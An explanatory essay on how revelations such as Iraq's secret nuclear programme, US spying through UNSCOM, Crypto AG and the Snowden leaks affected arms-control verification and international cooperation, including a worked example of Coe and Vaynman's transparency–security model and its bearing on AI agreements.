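# How revelations of secret surveillance and hidden capabilities affect international cooperation on AI

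## What a revelation tells other states

States rely on one another's equipment, networks and promises, and sometimes one discovers that another has been spying through a shared system, sabotaging its machines or building a weapon in secret. Such a discovery can lead governments to make a stronger agreement, or help end an existing one. Both happened with Iraq in the 1990s.

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, uncovered a large secret Iraqi effort to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Member states responded by strengthening inspections beyond Iraq. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and information on the whole fuel cycle, from mine to waste. The Security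 Council had separately set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's security services. UNSCOM never resumed work in Iraq.

Each discovery was only one cause of what followed. Iraq had barred UNSCOM's inspections on 5 August 1998 and its monitoring on 31 October, and the staff had left Baghdad just before American and British air strikes that December, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq, which the United States and Britain opposed. The commission was therefore already out of the country when the spying reports appeared, and they destroyed much of the credibility it would have needed to return. Pierre Goldschmidt,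 then the IAEA's head of safeguards (its system of accounting and inspection), wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that difficulties in checking North Korea's first declaration in 1992, and the work of checking South Africa's abandoned weapons programme, had also prompted the safeguards reforms.

### The basic terms

A *revelation* is the moment when other states learn of a capability, programme or operation that its owner had kept secret. It may come through a leak, discovery, defection or announcement. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, caused one in June 2013 by leaking documents on American surveillance.

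A revelation usually exposes one of two kinds of secret. A *covert capability* is a means of spying, sabotage or attack whose existence or reach its owner hides. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts how the CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service jointly ran Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and spied for decades through its rigged cipher machines. A *hidden programme* is work that a state carries on in secret although an agreement forbids it or requires the state to declare it. The Soviet Union, for example, went on developing biological weapons after joining the 1972 convention that bans them. The difference matters because a hidden programme breaks a particular promise, and the treaty often provides somewhere to complain. The US–Soviet nuclear treaties set up joint commissions where either side could raise a suspected violation. Crypto AG's customers had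 no such commission, because they had only bought a product.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what another state is doing, with or without its consent. A satellite can photograph a missile base without permission, but putting a camera inside a factory requires it. *Verification* means using monitoring to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. In the early 1980s, for example, the United States detected the Soviet Union building a large early-warning radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood far inland, so American officials concluded that it broke the treaty. Detecting the radar was monitoring, and judging it against the treaty was verification. No outside body made that judgement. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring,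 Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each side analysed the data for itself, and that the result was almost always a matter of judgement because the data or the treaty's wording could be ambiguous.

States do not expect verification to catch every violation. American negotiators aimed to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification centre, describes three functions of verification: it detects cheating, it deters cheating because states can never be sure of escaping notice, and it gives honest states a regular way to show that they comply. The handbook also warns of a rare abuse, in which a cheating state passes its inspections and then uses the result to claim that it has complied.

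In computer security, a *backdoor* is a concealed feature that lets someone who knows of it bypass a system's protections or change its behaviour. In July 2025 China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia, the American chipmaker, explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists yet. Anthropic, an American AI company, said in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them in critical infrastructure. Because a backdoor is put in on purpose, its discovery raises the question of who planted it. A zero-day is normally a mistake that an outsider notices before the maker does, so people ask who knew about it and for how long.

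### Why rivals cooperate, and what they share

The plainest reason to limit arms is to save money. States spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that two rivals who agreed to limit their arms could in principle spend less and keep the same balance of power. They attribute the rarity of such deals to the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets an adversary can exploit.

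Rivals have other reasons to cooperate, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) collects examples. Some dangers need joint action. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leader in a technology sometimes gains by sharing part of it. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Accidental escalation threatened both countries, and the early devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without compromising weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, which made rival militaries more predictable. The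 country being photographed could first inspect the aircraft to check that it carried only the agreed sensors. Rivals also cooperate to share costs, as on the International Space Station.

Governments can sign arms treaties without much trust in each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments seek advantage from these treaties as well as disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration combined these purposes when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. A government that signs to gain an edge already assumes that the other side is self-interested, so evidence of the other side's bad conduct may not surprise it much, and it may still find the treaty useful.

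A state's prior expectations also seem to affect the kind of agreement it will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that arms control becomes possible when domestic change in a rival, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes the future uncertain. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk and insist on intensive verification. If that is right, the same revelation could affect two governments quite differently, depending on how far each had trusted its partner.

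Rival states often share in four ways, and each exposes them to a different kind of harm. The most common is using the same network or supplier. Crypto AG sold encoding devices to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020), and buyers who could not examine the mathematics inside had to trust the seller. States and companies also share technical standards, the specifications that let products from different countries work together. Firms adopt them to keep access to foreign markets, and a weakness in a specification passes into every product that follows it correctly.

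Inspection access is the most demanding to share because it brings foreigners inside sensitive sites, yet it is common. By the end of 1999 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 139 states and had carried out just over 2,200 inspections in a year. For AI, information about incidents is the newest of the four. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Economic officials had earlier discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A government that reports an accident honestly also reveals weaknesses in its own systems to its rival.

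### Three things to learn from one event

Other states can learn from a revelation what the exposed state can do, how it treats its partners, and how much previous monitoring failed to detect. A revelation can be alarming in one of these respects and trivial in another.

The news about Claude Mythos Preview was mainly about what the model could do. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) described a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks, with no human help after the first prompt. Anthropic had broken no treaty by building it, but foreign governments still had to take into account that a US company had such a tool and was choosing who could use it.

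The Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, worried American officials because of Soviet conduct rather than the radar's military value. Podvig and Woolf judge that it was unsuited to directing a missile defence and could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so the United States did not need a military response. But a government that had ignored one clause of the ABM Treaty for convenience might be ignoring others, and the Soviet Union at first defended the radar as a space-surveillance station, which the treaty would have permitted. It later admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Politics also played a part. The Reagan administration made its accusation public shortly after unveiling the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend US territory against missiles that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and the Soviet breach gave it an argument against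 the plan's opponents. The episode was, if anything, reassuring about the ability to detect violations, because American monitoring had caught the radar while it was still under construction.

Iraq in 1991 was bad news on all three counts. On ability, Iraq admitted that July to working on three methods of enriching uranium, and documents that inspectors seized in September described work on an implosion bomb. The United States had abandoned one of the methods, electromagnetic separation, decades earlier. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, argued that modern computers and magnet technology could transform the process for a country that did not mind the expense, though some commentators called it obsolete. Thorne, who had led one of the inspection teams, wanted those working against the spread of nuclear weapons to stop ruling methods out.

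Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Its first declaration after the Gulf War, on 18 April 1991, denied that it had any material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials then kept inspectors waiting at the gates of military camps while trucks carried the evidence away. In July, the government still maintained that it had complied with the treaty.

The news about monitoring was perhaps the most unsettling, because it concerned more countries than Iraq. IAEA inspectors had visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but safeguards covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. According to Goldschmidt, the safeguards system had rested on a tacit assumption that each state's declaration was complete. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities,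 where they checked that the state's figures were correct. They had little chance of noticing an activity that used none of the declared material. PNNL, a US national laboratory, states more bluntly in its training material that Iraq and North Korea showed the IAEA was not equipped to detect undeclared work.

Governments responded differently to each of these lessons. Iraq's ability and conduct called for action against Iraq alone, and in August 1991 the Security Council ordered it to halt all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The gap in monitoring concerned every state, since a system that had missed this programme could miss another one elsewhere, and closing it meant asking law-abiding states to accept closer inspection as well. This went slowly, and by mid-December 1999 the IAEA's board had approved 46 Additional Protocols allowing such inspection,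 of which eight were in force.

Other states also learned something about conduct and monitoring from the UNSCOM affair, but this time the state under suspicion had been helping the inspectors. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, *The Washington Post* reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, and the commission's past and present heads both denied knowing of any such operation. After 1991 the obvious remedy had been to give inspectors more access, but that was much harder to propose to a government that thought the access was the danger.

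### Eight revelations, 1989–2026

| Case | What came out | How | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1989–92 | Banned weapons programme | Defection, then official admission | Vladimir Pasechnik; Boris Yeltsin |
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret nuclear weapons programme | Inspections and intelligence tips | IAEA inspectors |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1999 | US spying through UNSCOM | Officials talking to the press | *Washington Post*, *Boston Globe* |
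| Stuxnet, 2010 | Software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | Analysis of infected computers | Private security firms |
| Snowden, 2013 | Mass US surveillance | Leaked documents | Edward Snowden, through journalists |
| Crypto AG, 2020 | Rigged cipher machines | Classified CIA history | *Washington Post*, ZDF, Swiss television |
| Nvidia H20 chips, 2025 | Alleged backdoors (Nvidia denies them) | Public summons | Chinese internet regulator |
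| Claude Mythos, 2026 | AI that finds and exploits zero-days | Accidental exposure, then announcement | Anthropic |

Only one of the eight revelations came from treaty inspectors, who succeeded after a war, backed by a Security Council resolution and guided by aerial photographs from national intelligence services. The rest came from a defector, a contractor, reporters, security firms, a regulator and a company. Some of these sources had their own reasons for speaking when they did, and their evidence varies widely in quality. The H20 entry, for example, is an accusation. The first news of Mythos came out by accident. Anthropic had mistakenly marked more than 3,000 internal files as public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Tauschek, 2026), and people found the model described in them on 26 March, twelve days before the company announced it.

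The date of a revelation can also mislead, since it shows when a secret came out but not how long it had been kept. American and German intelligence services signed their agreement on Crypto AG in 1970, half a century before the public learned of it.

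## Why states refuse inspections, and how a revelation changes the calculation

Coe and Vaynman built a formal model of the transparency–security trade-off, which can give even a state that keeps all its promises good reason to refuse inspections. They wanted to explain why arms control is rare. Fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain this, because a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to notice any cheating at once and respond. Neither side would then need to trust the other, yet states seldom grant that much access.

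### The bargain

The model has two states that dispute something, such as territory or influence. The arming state may build new weapons, and the monitoring state tries to find out whether it is doing so. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a division of what they dispute or takes a costly action, which can represent anything from sanctions or counter-arming to invasion. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides in turn whether to admit monitors, accept the offer, and invest in arms. An investment may fail for many rounds before it succeeds. Both states know when it succeeds, because new weapons win concessions only if the other side knows about them.

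Without an agreement, the arming state invests and keeps monitors out. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that it does this because the monitors' findings would help its rival in a conflict, not to hide the investment, which both sides expect anyway.

An agreement can spare both states the cost of arming and fighting. The monitoring state offers a more generous share than the other could otherwise get, and the arming state refrains from arming. If cheating comes to light, the generous share stops and both return to whatever they would have done without a deal. In a *closed deal* the monitoring state relies on its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Such a deal is possible if and only if

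δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round's investment in arms succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
| k | Cost of one round's investment | 0.1 |
| S | What the two states together gain from a deal, compared with having none | 2 |
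| W | Value of conflict to the arming state once it has the new weapons | 7 |
| V | What the arming state gets if the monitoring state catches it and ends the deal | 2 |

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The arming state pays k now for a chance λ of getting W instead of V in the next round. The left side is what the state risks losing. Its cheating is discovered if the weapons work or if the monitoring state detects the attempt, which has a combined probability of λ + τ(1−λ). The arming state then loses its reward, which is at most S because the monitoring state would rather have no deal than pay more.

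### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real states. If each round of peace is worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Conflict before arming is worth 6 to the monitoring state and 2 to the other. Conflict after arming is worth 1 to the monitoring state and 7 to the other.

Without a deal, these two states would fight. The monitoring state can get 6 by acting first. The arming state, if left alone to build its weapons, could expect about 4.1 even if it received nothing in the meantime. They would need 10.1 in total to keep the peace, but peace is worth only about 9.6 after subtracting the cost of arming. Conflict gives the monitoring state 6 and the arming state 2, so a deal worth 10 would produce a joint gain, S, of 2.

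The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 2), or 0.8. The amount at risk reaches 0.8 when τ is about 0.31, so spies and satellites must catch at least roughly three attempts in ten for the deal to hold. It holds at τ = 0.4, where the amount at risk is 0.936, but fails at τ = 0.2, where it is 0.648. A state that cheated every round would have a 38 percent chance of finishing its weapons before detection at τ = 0.4 and a 56 percent chance at τ = 0.2.

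Discovery of a hidden programme can move two states from one case to the other. Suppose the monitoring state signed believing that τ was 0.4, then learns from the discovery that it was 0.2. The weapons and the stakes are the same, but the monitoring state now knows that the other state would do better to cheat even if the monitoring state handed over its whole gain from the deal.

Learning that a rival is more capable than expected raises the amount of monitoring needed, τ, even if nobody has cheated. If the monitoring state learns that each round's investment has a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.2, the required τ rises from 0.31 to about 0.56. If it learns instead that the weapons would make conflict worth 8 to the other side rather than 7, the required τ is about 0.43. Either discovery would end a deal that worked at 0.4. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons: an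 agreement that allows a technically skilled state a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few extra warheads then matter less.

The model assumes that either state will break a deal whenever doing so benefits it, so evidence of a rival's dishonesty matters in the model only if it also reveals something about weapons or monitoring. The American reaction to the Krasnoyarsk radar shows that this is a gap.

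### What inspections cost

After the discovery, the two states could try an *open deal*, in which the arming state admits inspectors. If this raised τ to 0.8 and inspections had no other effect, the deal would hold comfortably. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections have no other effect, some level of monitoring short of perfect always supports a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is because perfect monitoring would leave a cheater no better off than it would be without a deal.

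The monitoring state also learns things from inspections that would help it in a conflict. Suppose that conflict is now worth 6.5 to the monitoring state and 1.5 to the inspected state. The inspected state could cheat while the inspectors are present, and a deal must be worth about 2.7 to it to deter that. It could also expel the inspectors and then start arming. The monitoring state would know immediately, but the inspected state would no longer be exposed, and conflict would be worth 2 to it again. To deter this as well, the deal must be worth at least about 2.9 to the inspected state.

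The monitoring state can therefore get at most about 7.1. That is more than the 6.5 it would get from attacking, so it keeps its word. Suppose leaked inspection data, such as the location of command posts, raises the value of attacking to 7.5. The monitoring state would then rather attack than accept 7.1, and the other state, knowing this, refuses to let inspectors in.

The paper's proposition on open deals gives the same result. Besides a condition on covert cheating, it requires that

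1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

where Wₒ is what conflict is worth to the monitoring state while the other is open to inspection. The left side adds the round of peace that passes before either can act, the monitoring state's gain from attacking, and the inspected state's gain from expelling inspectors and arming. It comes to 9.45 when Wₒ is 6.5, which is within the 10 available. When Wₒ is 7.5 it comes to 10.35, and no division of the 10 will satisfy both.

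Coe and Vaynman use "transparency requirement" for the least monitoring that deters cheating, and "security requirement" for the most monitoring that the inspected state can safely allow. In the example, catching about 37 percent of attempts would be enough to deter cheating, so catching 80 percent is far more than the deal needs. If the extra access is what exposes the secrets, the two states may be able to save the deal by allowing less access.

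In the model's terms, the 1991 discovery in Iraq lowered other states' estimates of τ, and the reports of spying through UNSCOM raised their estimates of Wₒ.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must look at and what is near it. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, so inspectors need only limited access to check a ban on making nuclear explosive material. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require access to many military bases, because a state can do the work quickly and pass it off as testing of ordinary explosives. Politics also matters, because a country with a free press and privately owned plants has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than one whose army runs both the factories and internal security.

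### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it obvious that spies and newspapers would notice new ones. A country might hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter. The limits restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon them.

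The same governments discussed armies and air forces but agreed on nothing. Conscripts could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and factories that made airliners could make bombers, so spies could not establish much, though inspectors could have. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France believed that this had worked. Yet Britain resisted inspections on its own territory because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to defend it against Germany. American officials did not want Japanese inspectors learning about the defences of the Philippines.

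This is good evidence because it comes from internal papers, in which officials gave reasons they would not have given in public. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records for another explanation, that governments were trying to ban offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Each delegation at the conferences tended to call its own favourite weapons defensive.

Both superpowers understood the trade-off from early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA study concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but expose more American secrets. The dispute over a nuclear test ban was partly about how many on-site inspections to allow, since seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year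 and Washington wanted seven. The treaty the two sides signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the one kind that required inspectors.

However, the United States sometimes publicly demanded inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, verified by inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on satellites for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the agreement possible. Because satellites could count silos and submarines, the treaty covered those instead of the missiles themselves. The freeze had also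 faced an obstacle outside Coe and Vaynman's model, since it would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers. New START, the last treaty setting limits of this general kind on the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) records in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

The clearest case of states refusing inspections comes from the negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify the treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them as spying, and American officials came to see that they could not accept them either. Sceptics in Washington nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors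 visit a breakfast-cereal factory.

Engineers then found a way to collect less information. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had identical first stages but different second stages. American specialists designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. The method could not rule out all cheating, but both governments judged that it would catch enough. Soviet officials still complained later that the images were a few centimetres larger than the agreement permitted.

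Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors of Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning their weakness and disorganisation. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without doing much harm to the country's military power. So the same factories and forces looked dangerous to expose in 1983 and fairly safe a few years later. This supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that perceptions of the trade-off determine whether states accept inspections, and suggests that a change of leadership can alter those perceptions quickly.

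A state may still oppose inspections after a revelation plainly shows that monitoring has failed. In 1991, after learning of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States still opposed routine inspections under the biological weapons treaty, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in the most expensive rivalries. But we can't tell from this how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and three settings that Coe and Vaynman picked themselves are not enough to establish how often it is decisive.

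### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined a wider sample of 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, which gave 29 cases because some changed character over time. Nearly all the technologies had civilian uses, so the study assessed each case on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It is affected by size, manufacturing methods, where a state deploys the equipment and how quickly it could convert civilian equipment to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industries use the technology. A monitor needs to see more when distinguishability is low, and what it sees reveals more about the state's other activities when integration is high.

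| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Breadth of use | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, some checked only by satellite |
| Easily | Wide | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| With difficulty | Narrow | Production of nuclear explosive material | Intrusive inspections of a few activities |
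| With difficulty | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Inspections can succeed even when a nuclear weapons programme closely resembles a civilian one, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or air force. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed inspectors because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. When West Germany considered the treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but had no comparable fear for the country's conventional defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

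By contrast, military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. In the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 all failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. The collapse of US–Soviet relations after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 is the usual explanation for the failures, but it is unlikely to be the whole one, because the first round had already stalled by then and the same two governments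 had signed an agreement on long-range missiles that June.

Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about SALT I. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. Vaynman and Volpe think the problem was that Soviet military missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known centres. Either change would raise τ, the chance of detection, so the treaty is consistent with both accounts, and both may be partly right.

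The hardest group has only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, though a poorly verified one. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to join this group, and suggest that states regulate how they use it instead of who possesses it. This forecast goes beyond their evidence, because their sample deliberately left out components and technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as such an enabling technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is less pessimistic, and argues that limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could work even if the trade-off were far from ideal.

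Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, since it may also improve spying. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that it matters whether the inspected state can control, and be seen to control, what information the other side collects. The INF scanner met this condition. Software that draws conclusions from many harmless-looking records may not, because the inspected state cannot know what a rival will be able to work out from the stored data in ten years.

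### Where the model falls short

Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know every value in the model except whether the arming state has invested. If that were true, nobody would ever discover a hidden programme under an arms deal, because states would sign only deals that neither wanted to break. Hidden programmes exist because governments misjudge their own monitoring or their rival's temptations. They also misjudge their rival's fears. American officials mostly failed to see that inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's personal safety, and took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A revelation is best understood as correcting such mistaken beliefs. The model can compare the situations before and after a revelation, but it does not explain how governments move from one to the other or what they do while they still disagree about the facts.

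The model also leaves out false alarms, though it allows detection to miss an attempt to arm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results qualitatively, but that a high rate would make deals harder because honest states would be punished. In the worked example, even low rates make a considerable difference. If each alarm ends the closed deal for good, as detected cheating does, and an honest state sets one off in 2 percent of rounds, the required τ rises from 0.31 to 0.43. At 5 percent it rises to about 0.62. Real governments usually ask for an explanation before giving up on a treaty, which softens the effect. But the model excludes revelations that nobody can confirm, such as China's accusation about Nvidia's H20 chip.

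The model also treats cheating as all or nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar simplification in a model of AI agreements, but notes that real conduct ranges from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Much of the diplomacy after a revelation is about where in that range the revealed conduct falls.

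Coe and Vaynman's values also stay fixed from round to round, apart from the shift when a state finishes its weapons. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops this assumption for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a state that secretly broke it could catch up and the less time the other side would have to respond. In Gan's illustrative calculation, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets, while Coe and Vaynman count that harm but treat inspectors' budgets as negligible. A pause agreement would involve both the spending and the harm, so it might not last as long as Gan's figure implies.

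Real agreements usually involve more than two parties, but Coe and Vaynman's model has only two. When they extend it to let both states arm and monitor each other, they find that a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal. The extended model leaves out allies, though British ministers in the 1930s feared what an ally would conclude. It also leaves out states that watch from outside and revise their opinion of their own inspectors.

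Outside inspectors could in principle remove the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state has complied. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectors would report cheating if they found it, and that neither government had agents among them. American spying through UNSCOM gave states a concrete reason to doubt that inspection teams are free of such agents.

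## Cloud services, cables and data after the Snowden disclosures

Governments can turn inspectors away more easily than they can keep their citizens and companies off foreign internet services. By 2013 American firms held a large part of the world's email, documents and customer records. No treaty limited what the US government could do with them, so other governments had no agreement to invoke when Snowden's documents came out.

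### What the documents showed

The Guardian began reporting on the Snowden documents on 5 June 2013. According to Pohle and Van Audenhove's *Post-Snowden Internet Policy* (2017), the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ had two main ways of collecting foreigners' communications. Under the PRISM programme, the NSA obtained data from at least nine American internet companies, including Google and Facebook. Under TEMPORA, GCHQ intercepted traffic passing through fibre-optic cables. Either programme could collect an email that a German sent to a colleague through an American service. Encrypting the connection would help protect the message from the cable tap but not from PRISM, because the company held a readable copy.

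PRISM rested on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Section 702 lets the NSA collect the calls and messages of non-Americans outside the United States without a warrant for each person, and it requires American companies to comply. This made a supplier's nationality a security question even if its products were sound and it acted honestly. Earlier concerns had also involved compromised products, since Crypto AG had sold its customers rigged machines and the Snowden documents pointed to an NSA effort to weaken an encryption standard.

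The agencies had also spied on targets well outside counterterrorism, including Brazilian president Dilma Rousseff, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, German chancellor Angela Merkel, the World Bank, Amnesty International and preparations for the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit.

People suspected some of this before the Snowden disclosures. When the American hosting company Rackspace built data centres in Australia in 2012, a local competitor warned customers that US authorities could use the Patriot Act to reach their data (Castro and McQuinn, 2015, *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*). The Snowden documents added evidence, including programme names and targets, that officials could no longer dismiss.

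### Public protest and private cooperation

Rousseff cancelled a planned visit to the United States in September 2013. A month later, after news that the NSA had monitored Merkel's phone, the chancellor said that "spying among friends is completely unacceptable". Germany and Brazil then drafted a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted in December. It declares that "unlawful or arbitrary" surveillance violates the rights to privacy and free expression, but it is not binding, and its wording lets any government argue that its own surveillance is lawful.

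Germany also sought a "no-spy" agreement with Washington, but the talks failed. President Obama said in May 2014 that the United States had no blanket no-spy agreement with any country. Such an agreement would have been hard to verify, because Germany could have detected violations only by catching American spies.

Meanwhile the two countries' intelligence services went on working together. Steiger, Schünemann and Dimmroth, in a study in the collection edited by Pohle and Van Audenhove, describe a "paradoxical mismatch between harsh criticism and stable cooperation". The only real interruption came in May 2015, when Germans learned that the NSA had used its partnership with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, to spy on targets in Germany and the EU. The BND stopped sharing data from its listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria until January 2016. In October 2016 parliament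 passed a law that made it easier for the BND to share information with other services and, according to its critics, legalised surveillance that had been illegal.

To find out why, the three researchers read 287 parliamentary and government documents from the two years after the first leaks. Members of parliament mostly put freedom ahead of security, while ministers and officials treated security as a precondition for freedom. Speakers on both sides accepted that Germany depended on American intelligence to prevent attacks. Thomas de Maizière, the interior minister, called the security partnership irreplaceable and wanted to deepen it. One member of the governing party argued that Washington would ignore German criticism as long as Germany had to ask for American data in serious situations.

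The researchers found the study's documents by searching for "cyber security" and "cyber attack". This would have excluded speeches about privacy that used neither term, so the sample probably overstates how much officials talked about threats. The record of the government's actions is stronger evidence than the speeches.

Germany was also in an awkward position to complain, because its own services had benefited from American collection and the BND had run Crypto AG with the CIA. French intelligence also cooperated with the NSA, and after the Paris attacks of January 2015 France passed its most extensive surveillance law to date. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act followed in November 2016. Pohle and Van Audenhove conclude that most reforms of this period adapted the law to what the agencies were already doing, or widened their powers. Terrorism explains much of the timing, but the disclosures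 probably contributed too, since practices that had been safe while secret now needed a legal basis.

The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But ten years after the leaks, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the NSA was still using Section 702 to collect foreigners' communications. The surveillance that had angered other countries was therefore still in place when European courts considered it.

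### The European court rulings

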